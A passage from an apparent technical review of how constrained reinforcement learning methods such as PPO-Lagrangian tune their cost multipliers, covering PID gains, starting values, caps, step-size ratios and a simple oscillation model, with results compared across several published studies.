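| 1 | 60 | +35 | 35 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 40 | +15 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 40 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

In round 2, cost is falling but still over budget. The gradient update raises λ, while the rule with a proportional term lowers it slightly. In a real run, these different λ values would lead to different costs in later rounds, so the table shows only how the rules differ on the same input.

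A proportional term alone can't keep cost at the budget, because it is zero when the violation is zero. If λ* is 1 and K_P is 0.25, cost has to stay 4 above the budget to keep λ at 1. As the running sum grows, it supplies more of λ, and the violation shrinks towards zero.

The derivative term can raise λ before cost reaches the budget. On DoggoButton1, it removed an overshoot in cost that remained with only the other two terms. On PointGoal1, Stooke and colleagues raised the budget from 10 to 35 after 5 million time steps, and cost rose more gradually with the derivative term than without it.

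Single-round costs are noisy, so the implementation smooths them before computing the proportional and derivative terms. It also measures the rise in cost over 15 rounds instead of one. The amount of smoothing and the length of this window are further settings to choose.

### The gain sweep

In the founding experiment on the multiplier's learning rate, from the same paper, Stooke and colleagues varied K_I over several orders of magnitude, with K_P at 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs for each combination. They used four Safety Gym tasks, each with its own budget: PointGoal1 (25), CarButton1 (50), DoggoGoal2 (50) and DoggoButton1 (200). They trained the policy using PPO with a step size of 0.0001. For each batch of about 13,300 time steps, they updated λ once and made eight passes over the batch to update the policy.

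Their measure of safety adds up the violations over all rounds of training, counting rounds under budget as zero, so lower is better. Since a robot that never moves would get a perfect score, the measure is only useful together with the return.

With K_P = 0, which is the ordinary gradient update, cost on DoggoGoal2 swung widely and slowly around the budget when K_I was low. As K_I increased, the swings became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but return fell at high K_I.

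With K_P at 0.25 or 1, most of the swings were indistinguishable from noise once K_I was above 0.0001, and return stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1, so the usable range of K_I spanned about three orders of magnitude. Some of these settings achieved a combination of high return and low total violation that no value of K_I achieved without the proportional term. On all four tasks, the proportional term lowered the total violation for K_I below 0.1. Above that value, the running sum changed so fast that it dominated λ, and K_P had little effect.

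A high K_I lowers return because a single violation can take most of the weight off reward. The policy's training objective in these experiments gives cost a weight of u = λ/(1 + λ) and reward a weight of 1 − u. At K_I = 0.1, a violation of 25 in the units of the update takes λ from 0 to 2.5 and u from 0 to 0.71. At K_I = 0.001, the same violation takes u only to 0.02. Only about 13 episodes end in each batch, so violations of that size can be partly due to chance. In a run on DoggoButton1 with K_I = 0.1, u jumped between its extremes from one round to the next, and whenever u is close to 1, the policy learns almost nothing about reward. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, u was much steadier, cost stayed mostly free of swings, and return was higher.

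The sweep is good evidence that a proportional term makes K_I easier to choose on these tasks. It is weaker evidence that PID is easy to tune overall, because it included only two non-zero values of K_P, a factor of four apart, and only four runs per point, which is few for tasks this noisy. In the later benchmark from Ji and colleagues, their version of PID did worse than PPO-Lagrangian on some tasks.

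### Do fast multipliers cause oscillation?

In Stooke and colleagues' sweep, a high learning rate removed the swings in cost. This conflicts with Ji and colleagues' rule of thumb that a high rate causes oscillation, though the 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues gives that rule some support.

They varied η in the TD3-based method with a single λ, on a task in which a car has to keep to a speed limit. They also varied it in Feasible Actor-Critic, in which a neural network assigns a separate multiplier to each state, using MetaDrive. They report that swings in λ carried over into the learning curves and that raising η could make performance much worse, especially for Feasible Actor-Critic. They advise keeping η far below the policy step size, and they use 0.00001 for η and 0.0003 for the policy.

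The evidence consists of learning curves on one task per algorithm, and the paper uses them to argue for its own method, which has a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier. A low η also did not guarantee safety. In the paper's main experiments, on a speed-limit task with a four-legged robot, the method with a single λ ended up breaking the speed limit in 27 percent of time steps, with a 95 percent confidence interval of ±14 points over five seeds. Its discounted cost limit corresponds to breaking the speed limit in about one time step in 1,000.

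The studies may disagree partly because λ can oscillate while cost does not. In the fast run from Stooke and colleagues, λ swung violently while cost stayed steady. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since Zhang and colleagues also saw disturbances in the learning curves for return and cost. The experiments also differ in the optimiser, in how they measure the violation and in how far the policy adapts between multiplier updates. Whether a faster multiplier damps or destabilises training depends particularly on how far the policy adapts between updates, which neither study varied separately.

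### Published settings

| Implementation | η or gains | Rule for λ | λ moves once per | Policy step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues | 0.035 | Adam | 20,000 time steps | 0.0003 |
| Multi-agent PPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues | 0.78 | Plain gradient | (batches of 10,000 time steps) | 0.0005 |
| PPO with PID, Ji and colleagues | K_P 0.1, K_I 0.01, K_D 0.01 | PID | 20,000 time steps | 0.0003 |
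| PPO-Lagrangian, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* | 0.035, in some runs 0.07 | Adam | 20,000 time steps | 0.0003 |
| PPO with PID, Stooke and colleagues | K_I varied, including 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1; K_P 0, 0.25 or 1 | PID | about 13,300 time steps | 0.0001 |
| TD3-Lagrangian, Zhang and colleagues | 0.00001 | Plain gradient | gradient step on 256 stored time steps | 0.0003 |

The repeated value of 0.035 probably does not come from independent tuning. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* used the OmniSafe library, which comes from many of the same people as SafePO, and its PID gains also match SafePO's. SafePO also uses 0.035 for two other Lagrangian methods, whose policy updates differ from PPO's.

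SafePO's η for PPO-Lagrangian is more than 100 times its policy step size. This ratio doesn't show whether λ or the policy moves faster, because PPO-Lagrangian makes up to 40 passes over each batch for every change in λ. The advice to keep η far below the policy step size comes from an algorithm that updates λ and the policy at similar intervals, so it doesn't directly apply here.

Anyone who copies a value of η also has to copy the batch size, because halving the batch from 20,000 to 10,000 time steps doubles the number of updates. At the same violation, λ then rises about twice as fast per time step, under both Adam and the plain rule. The units of cost matter too. Stooke and colleagues list a cost scaling of 1/10 among their settings, and if it applies to the violation, their K_I of 0.01 corresponds to 0.001 on raw costs.

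## The multiplier's starting value, parameterisation and cap

The running sum in the gradient update starts from λ0, so a run with λ0 = 0.5 behaves like one that started at 0 and has already accumulated a violation of 0.5/η. At η = 0.002, that violation is 250, or ten rounds at 25 over budget. If λ* is at least 0.5, starting at 0.5 lets the robot avoid those violations.

### Low and high starts

If λ0 is close to zero, the policy trains almost entirely on reward in the first rounds, and the robot may learn to drive straight through hazards before the penalty is large enough to matter. If λ0 is far above λ*, the penalty on each trip exceeds the reward for reaching the goal while the robot is still clumsy, so it may learn to stand still. Ji and colleagues describe the same trade-off.

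In simple cases, the effect of the starting value fades. Suppose the frontier is F(C) = 10√C and the budget is 25, so λ* is 1, and that η is 0.002 and the policy adapts fully after every update. With λ0 = 0.5, cost starts at 100, and λ comes within 10 percent of λ* after 9 updates. With λ0 = 2, cost starts at 6.25, and the return is 25 instead of the 50 achievable within the budget. λ then takes about 37 updates to come within 10 percent of λ*, because the violation can't go below −25, which limits each decrease in λ to 0.05.

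Stooke and colleagues point out that λ can drift even if it starts exactly at λ*, because each round only partly optimises the policy. On a speed-limit task, for instance, an untrained robot is probably too slow to break the limit. With zero cost and the settings above, λ would fall from a λ0 of 1 to 0 after 20 updates, possibly before the robot could run.

A tight budget and an unsafe initial policy cause the opposite problem, because they make the running sum grow quickly. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) replaces the sum in the PID update with a weighted average of past violations. But that average shrinks to zero along with the violation, so it can't hold cost at the budget, just as a proportional term can't.

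The most direct test of λ0 comes from Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*. They trained policies on recorded data and then continued in simulation with SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a learned multiplier to SAC. One version started at λ = 0, and the other at a value found by trial, 0.65 on the BallCircle task and 0.5 on CarRun. Both used the gradient update. Starting at zero led to large violations and slower convergence. The test doesn't cover starting values that are too high, and the tuned values were chosen on the same two tasks used for the comparison, which favours the tuned version.

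A multiplier from an earlier training stage may not be a usable starting value either. On BallCircle, a Lagrangian algorithm trained on the recorded data arrived at a multiplier of about 1,500, while the later stage needed about 0.65. Sensitivity to λ0 also depends on the algorithm. *CSPO* (2026) reports that its method, which strengthens the cost correction after violations, is comparatively robust to the choice of λ0.

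### When the effect lasts

A λ0 that is too high can keep affecting the policy after λ has fallen, if the policy has stopped exploring. A robot that has learned to stand still no longer reaches any goals, so its data contain almost no reward to learn from, and lowering λ changes little. A λ0 that is too low should be easier to correct, since a robot that drives through hazards keeps producing data about cost. This favours a low λ0 in simulation, where early violations do no harm.

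When Chen and colleagues continued training a policy and its value networks without correction, the policy stayed overly cautious. After 100 updates on BallCircle, cost was 0 against a limit of 20, and return had fallen from 166 to 55. A multiplier stuck at a high value is an unlikely cause, because this experiment used a PID-type rule that lowers λ while cost is under the limit. Chen and colleagues attribute the caution to the value networks, which predicted high cost for any action unlike those in the recorded data. When they re-estimated these networks before continuing, return reached 580 in the same number of updates, with a cost of 19.

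Ma, Ji and Gao (2024), in *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, describe how training can get stuck with policies that are too cautious or that stay over budget. They tested PPO-Lagrangian with five seeds on PointCircle1, and its final cost was 92 ± 105 against a budget of 25. With a spread that wide, some runs probably ended within budget and others far above it. Ma, Ji and Gao say Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value, λ0, but they did not vary it in these runs.

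In another experiment, they trained a four-legged robot with an algorithm that has no multiplier, starting with a loose budget and gradually tightening it. The robot scored 0.86, compared with 0.85 when the final budget applied throughout, so starting leniently made no clear difference there.

### Parameterisations

An implementation can store λ itself, or store another number z and compute λ from it. In the second case, a gradient step changes z by ηg × dλ/dz, which changes λ by roughly ηg × (dλ/dz)². Because the derivative is squared, a small one makes λ change much more slowly.

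- **Direct:** λ = z, cut off at zero. The derivative is 1.
- **Softplus:** λ = ln(1 + e^z). The derivative is e^z/(1 + e^z), which equals 1 − e^(−λ). It is close to λ when λ is small and close to 1 when λ is large.
- **Exponential, or log-space:** λ = e^z. The derivative is λ.
- **Softmax:** reward and all constraints share a total weight of 1. Constraint k gets w_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(a_0) + the sum of e^(z_j) over all constraints), where a_0 belongs to the reward. The derivative of w_k with respect to z_k is w_k(1 − w_k). With one constraint, the cost weight divided by the reward weight is e^(z − a_0), and this ratio plays the part of λ.
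- **Bounded weight:** u = λ/(1 + λ), which lies between 0 and 1. Its derivative with respect to λ is 1/(1 + λ)². In the other direction, λ = u/(1 − u), with derivative (1 + λ)².

The next table shows the effect of one step with ηg = 0.05, which could come from η = 0.002 and a violation of 25. In the last row, the step adds 0.05 directly to u.

| Parameterisation | λ after one step from 0.01 | λ after one step from 10 | Steps from 0.01 to 1 |
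|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.06 | 10.05 | 20 |
| Softplus | 0.010005 | 10.05 | about 2,100 |
| Exponential | 0.010005 | 16.5 | about 2,000 |
| Softmax, one constraint | 0.010005 | 10.04 | about 2,200 |
| Bounded weight | 0.064 | 23.4 | 10 |

Softplus, exponential and softmax multipliers grow slowly from near zero, because their derivative there is about λ and each step moves λ by only about ηgλ². At λ = 0.01, that is one ten-thousandth of the change from updating λ directly. A long period under budget makes this worse by shrinking λ further. Getting back to 1 from 0.001 takes roughly ten times as long as from 0.01.

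Adam makes the delay much shorter because it largely ignores the size of the gradient. At η = 0.035 and a constant violation, z rises by 0.035 per update, so a log-space multiplier grows by about 3.6 percent. It takes 132 updates to grow from 0.01 to 1, compared with 29 for a direct multiplier.

At high values, the log-space multiplier moves faster than the direct multiplier. With plain steps of ηg = 0.05, it needs 20 updates to rise from 1 to at least 10, while the direct multiplier needs 180. However, the last of those 20 updates takes it from 9.6 to 15.6, so a designer who wants quick progress towards a large λ* has to accept overshoot or reduce η.

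*Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* parameterises the multiplier λ in log space, starts it at a lower bound λ_min and caps it at an upper bound λ_max. The cost is the average thruster power in watts. During training, λ rose while the vehicles exceeded their power budget, then fell and settled. The trained policies drew less power than the unconstrained ones in all twelve combinations of vehicle and task.

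The study doesn't compare a bounded log-space multiplier with an ordinary one, so it shows only that the log-space version can work. It gives no values for the bounds or for η. Its update formula adds ηg to λ, whereas a plain gradient step on log λ would multiply λ by a factor. The difference matters most near λ_min, where the runs start.

Stooke and colleagues suggested controlling u directly but left experiments to later work. One risk, shown in the table, is that changing u by 0.05 changes λ only slightly when u is near 0 but by a very large amount when u is close to 1.

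### Large multipliers and large policy updates

The policy follows the gradient ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. If the two gradients have equal length, the cost term at λ = 99 is 99 times as long as the reward term, and a plain gradient step with the same policy step size p moves the policy parameters about 100 times as far as at λ = 0. Updates this large can destroy what the policy has learned.

Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ, which produces the weights u and 1 − u in their gain sweep:

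(J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ) = (1 − u)J_R − uJ_C.

Dividing the Lagrangian by 1 + λ makes the reward and cost weights add up to 1 without changing which policy is best for any fixed λ. If Adam updates the policy, it already cancels a constant factor in the gradient, but it adapts too slowly to cancel the change in gradient scale when λ jumps suddenly.

The drawback is that a large λ leaves little weight on reward, as in the sweep's runs with a high K_I. Reward gets 10 percent of the weight at λ = 9 and 1 percent at λ = 99. Raising λ from 99 to 199 hardly changes the weight on cost but halves the weight on reward.

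### Softmax multipliers

A constraint that takes a long time to satisfy can push an ordinary multiplier very high. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the softmax weights for this reason, with video-game characters in mind. To test the weights, they gave a SAC agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million time steps, and then replaced it with a feasible one for 2.5 million.

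With ordinary multipliers, λ kept growing, the value networks' errors diverged and performance collapsed, whereas with softmax weights both the multipliers and the errors stayed bounded. Roy and colleagues compared only these two versions, so the test supports bounding the weights in some way rather than using the softmax in particular. Dividing by 1 + λ would also have kept the weights below 1. For one constraint and plain gradient steps, the two methods are nearly the same once λ is large. In the table, the softmax row moves from 10 to 10.04 and the direct row from 10 to 10.05.

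The shared total becomes a problem when there are many constraints. If five constraints each have a z that exceeds a_0 by 3, only 1 percent of the weight remains for reward. Roy and colleagues trained an agent with five constraints for 10 million time steps, using five seeds. The agent learned to satisfy the constraints but failed at the task, and by then its behaviour could hardly change without breaking a constraint.

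To remedy this, they added a sixth constraint, which required the agent to reach its goal in 99 percent of episodes. They also gave the reward this constraint's weight whenever it was larger than the reward's own weight. The agent then learned the task and met all the constraints. The extra weight allowed the agent to behave unsafely on the way to a better policy, so the method suits training in simulation better than training on a real robot.

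### Caps

If λ is capped at a value λ_max below λ*, the policy that maximises the training objective is over budget. On the frontier F(C) = 10√C with a budget of 25, a cap of 0.5 leaves cost at 100 however long training lasts. The simple limit on the average violation also no longer holds once λ reaches the cap, because the cap discards part of each increase in λ.

Experiments with fixed multipliers suggest that a cap set too low would leave violations high. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), violations stayed high with multipliers fixed at 0.1 and 0.2. They were clearly lower at 0.4 and 0.5, close to the values the adjustable multipliers learned.

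If the cap is too low, the training log shows λ staying at λ_max while cost stays over budget. The log looks the same when no policy can meet the budget or when the policy is stuck in unsafe behaviour, so raising the cap will not always help.

A very high cap does little except prevent numerical overflow. Suppose early violations drive λ to a cap of 100 when λ* is 1. With η = 0.002 and a budget of 25, λ needs at least 1,980 rounds to fall back to λ*, and OmniSafe's example run has only 500. During those rounds the policy learns almost nothing about reward. With a cap of 2, λ could return to λ* in as few as 20 rounds.

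The best cap is therefore somewhat above λ*, but the designer doesn't know λ*, and it may differ by a factor of ten between tasks. A poor choice doesn't always do much harm. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), which introduced the FOCOPS algorithm, reports an average loss of only 0.3 percent without its cap.

### Published values

| Implementation | Parameterisation | Starting value | Cap |
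|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues | Direct | 0.001 | – |
| TD3-Lagrangian, Zhang and colleagues | Direct | 0 | – |
| PPO with PID, Stooke and colleagues | Direct, with the objective divided by 1 + λ | 0 | None |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Chen and colleagues | Direct | 0, or 0.65 and 0.5 after tuning | None |
| SAC-Lagrangian, Roy and colleagues | Softmax | z = 0.02 | Weights stay below 1 |
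| PPO-Lagrangian, *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* | Log-space | λ_min (no value given) | λ_max (no value given) |
| FOCOPS, *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* | Direct | – | 2 |

Most direct multipliers start at or near zero. Stooke and colleagues say that earlier theory gives little guidance on the starting value. They call λ0 = 1 the obvious choice once the reward and cost gradients have been scaled to equal length, although they kept 0 in their own runs.

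A starting value can't be copied from one parameterisation to another. A stored value of z = 0 means λ = 0 for a direct multiplier, 0.69 for softplus and 1 in log-space. The 0.02 that Roy and colleagues list is also a value of z, and if a_0 is 0, it would give a single constraint 50.5 percent of the total weight at the start, equivalent to a λ0 of about 1.02.

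## The relative speed of policy and multiplier

A dual step size η is fast or slow relative to how quickly the policy adapts. If the policy has nearly finished adapting to the current λ before λ is next updated, its cost shows whether that λ is too high or too low. If the policy has barely begun to adapt, the update relies on a cost that mostly reflects earlier values of λ.

### What the convergence proofs ask for

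Borkar (2005) and Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) gave the classical convergence proofs for reinforcement learning with a learned multiplier. The proofs use step sizes that shrink during training, with the multiplier's shrinking faster. In the standard form of the argument, the policy step size p_k and the dual step size η_k at update k meet three conditions:

- The steps in each sequence add up to infinity, so the policy and λ can travel any distance.
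- Their squares add up to a finite number, so the effect of noise dies out.
- The ratio η_k/p_k tends to zero, so λ eventually stands still from the policy's point of view.

For example, p_k = 1/k^0.6 and η_k = 1/k meet all three conditions. The ratio η_k/p_k is then 0.08 after 500 updates, the length of OmniSafe's example run, and 0.01 after 100,000.

Paternain and colleagues explain that this separation lets the proofs treat λ as constant while the policy adapts. The policy is then nearly optimal for each λ, and λ in effect descends the dual problem, which is convex and so has no false minima. The guarantees are still limited. According to Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the result from Tessler and colleagues covers only locally optimal policies, and Borkar's holds only in the limit of endless training. (This is a different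 group from the Chen and colleagues who tested starting values for λ.)

In practice, step sizes are usually constant, which leaves an error that more training can't remove. Chen and colleagues show that after N updates at a constant η, the best dual value reached so far is within

(λ0 − λ*)²/(2ηN) + ηG²/2 + the average policy error

of the optimum, where G is an upper limit on the size of the violation. A larger η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. If λ0 is 1 away from λ*, G is 100 and N is 500, the best η is about 0.00045, and the first two terms add up to about 4.5 units of return. The third term measures how far the policy falls short of the best one for each λ, and a better η alone doesn't remove it.

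That third term matters because most algorithms make only a few policy updates per multiplier update. Paternain and colleagues write that p should be much larger than η, but in their experiment p is 0.1 and η is 0.05. Both values stay constant, and the policy and multipliers both change at each of the 40,000 updates. The simulated robot still learned to avoid all five obstacles. It exceeded the required 99.9 percent safety, which they attribute to updating the policy and the multipliers together instead of solving for the policy at each λ.

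The robot's policy was also a weighted sum of fixed functions. The paper's convergence proof assumes that training always gets within a fixed distance of the best policy for the current λ, which nobody can check for a large neural network.

### A one-parameter model

A model with a single policy parameter x shows what the ratio of step sizes does. Let

J_R = −(a/2)(x − 1)², J_C = x, d = 0.

Return is highest at x = 1, but the budget requires x to be 0 or less. Since the budget is 0, x is also the violation, and a negative x means the policy is under budget. The constant a is the curvature of the frontier, and λ* equals its slope at the budget, which is also a.

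At each update, a gradient step changes x by p(a(1 − x) − λ) and λ by ηx. Treating the updates as continuous time, differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + pa·x′ + pη·x = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. Platt and Barr derived a general version for multiplier methods in 1988, and Stooke and colleagues start from it to analyse PID updates. The damping ratio compares the actual friction with the least friction that prevents oscillation:

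damping ratio = pa/(2√(pη)) = (a/2)√(p/η).

The system oscillates when the ratio of the multiplier step size to the policy step size, η/p, exceeds a²/4. Multiplying both step sizes by ten speeds up the system but doesn't change whether it oscillates, because the ratio stays the same.

On a straight frontier, a is 0, so there is no damping and cost oscillates around the budget forever, whatever the step sizes. Adding a proportional term to the multiplier provides damping by replacing a with a + K_P in the damping ratio. This is a one-parameter case of the result by Stooke and colleagues. For example, when a = 1 and p = η = 0.1, the damping ratio is 0.5, and setting K_P = 1 raises it to 1, the smallest value that stops the oscillation.

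Real updates come in separate steps, so their order matters too. With simultaneous updates, the policy update uses the old λ and the multiplier update uses the old cost. While the system oscillates, each update multiplies the squared size of the swing by 1 − pa + pη. When η is larger than a, this factor exceeds 1 and the swings grow. If the multiplier moves first and the policy update uses the new λ, the factor is 1 − pa, which doesn't depend on η. The swings then shrink as long as η is below 4/p − 2a, which is 38 for a = 1 and p = 0.1.

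The next table shows how the model evolves from x = 1 and λ = 0, with a = 1, p = 0.1 and λ cut off at zero as usual. The oscillation threshold for η is 0.025.

| η | Order of updates | Damping ratio | Lowest x | Highest λ | Updates until x stays within 0.1 of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Simultaneous | 1.58 | 0 | 1.00 | 216 |
| 0.1 | Simultaneous | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.34 | 48 |
| 2 | Simultaneous | 0.11 | −1.43 | 6.44 | Never |
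| 2 | Multiplier first | 0.11 | −0.71 | 4.64 | 24 |

At η = 0.01, cost falls smoothly towards the budget, but the policy spends more than 200 updates clearly over it. At η = 0.1, cost reaches the budget after 23 updates, dips below it and settles with small swings. At η = 2 with simultaneous updates, the cut-off stops the swings from growing without limit, and cost ends up in a permanent cycle of about 15 updates, between roughly −0.37 and 0.26, while λ moves between 0 and 2.4. If the multiplier moves first, the run at η = 2 settles faster than the run in any other row.

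Implementations of PPO-Lagrangian differ in whether the multiplier update uses data from the old policy or the new one. If it uses the batch that the old policy collected, the updates are simultaneous in the model's sense, even if the multiplier update comes second. This one-round delay hardly matters at a low η, but in the model it lowers the stability limit from 38 to 1.

A fast multiplier also reduces how far the cost swings after a given error in λ, because it corrects the error before the policy has moved far. If the policy is exactly at the budget and λ is wrong by an amount e, then x never moves further than e√(p/η) from the budget. In the model, the largest deviations are 0.83e at η = 0.01, 0.55e at η = 0.1 and 0.20e at η = 2 with the multiplier updated first.

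### Noise and late cost estimates

The traces assume that the algorithm knows the exact cost of the current policy. In practice it estimates the cost by averaging a few episodes, and each update adds the estimation error, multiplied by η, to λ. Suppose this error is random with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the multiplier moves first. The true cost then varies with a standard deviation of 0.014 at η = 0.01, 0.045 at η = 0.1 and 0.21 at η = 2. The corresponding standard deviations of λ are 0.015, 0.06 and 0.92. At η = 2, noise alone therefore makes λ vary with a standard deviation close to its optimal value of 1.

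A high η suppresses swings caused by a wrong λ but adds swings caused by noise. More episodes per batch reduce only the swings caused by noise, which is why a high η needs large batches.

A late cost estimate is more dangerous than a noisy one. The next table gives the largest η at which the model is stable, again with a = 1, p = 0.1 and the multiplier updated first.

| Cost estimate behind the multiplier update | Largest stable η |
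|---|---|
| Current policy | 38 |
| Policy one update earlier | 1 |
| Policy two updates earlier | 0.51 |
| Average over the last ten policies | 0.26 |
| Policy 200 updates earlier | below 0.01 |

Averaging over ten rounds reduces noise, but the average is 4.5 rounds old, so the designer has to lower η to keep training stable.

### Why advice on fast multipliers conflicts

In the gain sweep by Stooke and colleagues, raising the dual step size made cost swings smaller and faster until they disappeared. But Ji and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues, warn that a high step size causes oscillation. The model produces both the damping and the oscillation.

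The algorithm in the sweep updates λ from the latest batch and then updates the policy using the new λ. This order has the high stability limit. Within the oscillating range, the period and size of the swings are roughly proportional to 1/√η, so a hundredfold increase in η makes both about ten times smaller. This matches the cost oscillations that Stooke and colleagues observed. The violent movements of λ in their fastest runs are also consistent with a high η, which carries noise directly into the multiplier.

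When η is very low, the model does not oscillate, but the multiplier needs roughly a/η updates to remove two-thirds of its error, which may be more than the whole run contains. A designer could therefore eliminate slow swings by lowering η far enough, but the policy might then stay over budget until training stops.

The TD3-based method from Zhang and colleagues estimates the constraint violation with a cost network trained on stored experience. Both the network and the stored data lag behind the current policy, and a long lag sharply lowers the stable range of η, as the last rows of the delay table show. Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep η very small therefore makes sense for such an algorithm, but not for PPO-Lagrangian with fresh batches.

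This explanation is plausible but untested, because neither study varied the delay on its own. Real policies have thousands of parameters with different curvatures, and no one reports the value of *a* for these tasks.

In the model, a faster policy can also make training less stable. If the policy takes 40 gradient steps of p = 0.1 for every multiplier update, it moves 98.5 percent of the way to its best response, and the stability limit on η falls from 38 to about 2.1. With full adaptation the limit is 2a, because cost then responds fully to every change in λ. On the frontier 10√C with a budget of 25, the curvature a is 0.02, so plain gradient steps need an η below 0.04 to settle. Full adaptation makes each cost measurement a reliable guide to λ, as the proofs require, but it also makes a large η riskier.

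### Settings that change the ratio without changing either step size

Several settings that papers usually leave to an appendix affect how fast λ moves relative to the policy.

- Policy epochs, the passes that the algorithm makes over each batch, affect how far the policy adapts before λ changes again. But PPO restricts how far the policy can move in one round, which makes real adaptation smaller than the number of passes suggests.
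- The multiplier delay covers both a late start and the gap between updates. A late start has much the same effect as a low λ0.
- The cost-averaging window decides how old the measured violation is.
- Critic speed is the rate at which the networks that predict future reward and cost follow the current policy. Many algorithms train these networks, the critics, towards targets from a slowly moving copy. If the copy moves 0.5 percent of the way at each step, it lags by about 200 steps.
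- The multiplier's own optimiser can add lag, as Adam does when the violation changes sign.

In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) present an algorithm that learns from stored experience and updates the multiplier at every time step, but calculates the violation only from the average cost over the last training epoch. They chose this window so that the multiplier reflects situations the agent currently meets, not the older ones in its memory. Every update within an epoch therefore uses a similar estimate of the violation. If an epoch lasted 10,000 steps, a dual step size of 0.00001 would act like one update with a step size of 0.1, based on a cost estimate that is partly out of date.

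The nominal rate can be misleading, as in the SAC-Lagrangian baseline from the October 2026 paper by Simsir and colleagues. They use one set of settings for the two Goal tasks and another for the velocity and Circle tasks.

| Setting | Goal tasks | Velocity and Circle tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy step size | 0.000005 | 0.0003 |
| Critic step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Multiplier step size | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
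| λ moves once per | gradient step, after the first 100,000 steps | completed episode |
| Cost-averaging window | 10 | 1 |

The stored multiplier can move about 25 times faster per episode on the Goal tasks than on the Circle tasks, even though its step size is ten times smaller. The algorithm takes one gradient step every four time steps, so the multiplier is updated 250 times in a 1,000-step episode on the Goal tasks, while it is updated once per episode on the Circle tasks. Under a constant violation, each Adam step has a length of about η, so the multiplier can move by about 0.0025 per episode on the Goal tasks and 0.0001 on the Circle tasks.

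As reported, the second set of settings leaves λ almost unchanged. A run on HalfCheetah lasts a million time steps, or 1,000 episodes, so the stored value can change by only about 0.1 over the run. If this value is log λ and λ starts at 0.001, as Simsir and colleagues describe, λ would end near 0.0011. A policy trained with such a multiplier would learn almost entirely from reward, so a comparison with it would be weak evidence about SAC-Lagrangian with a working multiplier.

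The diffusion-based method proposed in the same paper also updates the multiplier only when episodes finish. Simsir and colleagues say they use a relatively high η of 0.1 on Swimmer because its episodes never end early, which makes updates rare. But HalfCheetah episodes don't end early either, and its η is 0.01. The higher η on Swimmer is probably also due to the penalty, which is λ times a fixed coefficient. This coefficient is 60 times smaller on Swimmer than on HalfCheetah, so λ has to rise further to have the same effect.

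### A policy step that shrinks as λ grows

A constant policy step size may work poorly even if η is well chosen, because changing λ changes the problem the policy has to solve. Chen and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian on CarRun, where a simulated car earns reward for driving towards a distant target and incurs cost for leaving its lane or speeding. They held λ fixed at 1 or 5 and tried two policy step sizes, with five runs each. A step size of 0.0006 was better at λ = 1, where 0.0003 left the policy over budget, but 0.0003 was better at λ = 5. With only two step sizes tested on one task, the experiment shows the direction of the effect but not the best step size at either λ.

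Their explanation is that λ changes the curvature of the Lagrangian. If L_R limits how quickly the gradient of the return can change and L_C limits how quickly the gradient of the cost can change, the limit for the Lagrangian is L(λ) = L_R + λL_C. A higher λ raises this limit, so gradient steps have to be shorter to avoid overshooting. In the one-parameter model, cost is linear in x, so L_C is 0 and λ doesn't change the curvature. If cost had a curvature of 1, like the return, the largest stable policy step would be 2/(1 + λ), which is 1 at λ = 1 and 1/3 at λ = 5.

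Chen and colleagues turn this into two rules by working out how much one gradient step can reduce the policy error. Minimising two different upper limits on that error gives policy step sizes of 1/(2L(λ)) and μ/(2L(λ)²), where μ is the least curvature of the objective in any direction. Since L and μ are expensive to estimate, the practical version replaces them with constants:

- InvLin: p = 0.001/(λ + 3)
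- InvQua: p = 0.015/(λ + 6)²

As λ rises from 1 to 5, InvLin lowers the policy step from 0.00025 to 0.000125, and InvQua lowers it from about 0.00031 to 0.00012. Each round of the algorithm computes p from the current λ, updates the policy, and then updates λ with a PID rule.

The derivation assumes that the objective is smooth with a single optimum, like a bowl, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is generally untrue in reinforcement learning. Even then, if L is ten times μ, the limit behind InvQua guarantees only that one step removes 0.25 percent of the squared distance to the best policy. The limit behind InvLin is too loose to guarantee any progress, although ordinary gradient-descent theory supports a step of that form.

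The theory also doesn't cover the objective used in the experiments, which already includes the factor 1/(1 + λ). With plain gradient steps, InvLin would therefore shrink the policy's updates a second time as λ grows.

The main experiments used four Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, Run and Circle, each with a ball or a car, and a cost budget of 10. Chen and colleagues compared both adaptive rules with constant policy step sizes of 0.0001, 0.00025, 0.0005 and 0.001, using five seeds each. The smallest constant was the worst on all four tasks, and the largest made return and cost fluctuate or lowered the average result. They report that the adaptive rules, using the same formula values on every task, beat every constant on the two Circle tasks and matched the best constant on the two Run tasks. They found a similar pattern with DDPG, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, where no constant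 step size worked on all four tasks.

They tested robustness only on CarRun, multiplying the constant step size of 0.00025 and the numerators of both formulas by each of eight factors between 0.2 and 4. The table shows return and cost for three of the factors.

| Factor | Constant | InvLin | InvQua |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 421, cost 9.6 | 502, cost 8.8 | 514, cost 11.5 |
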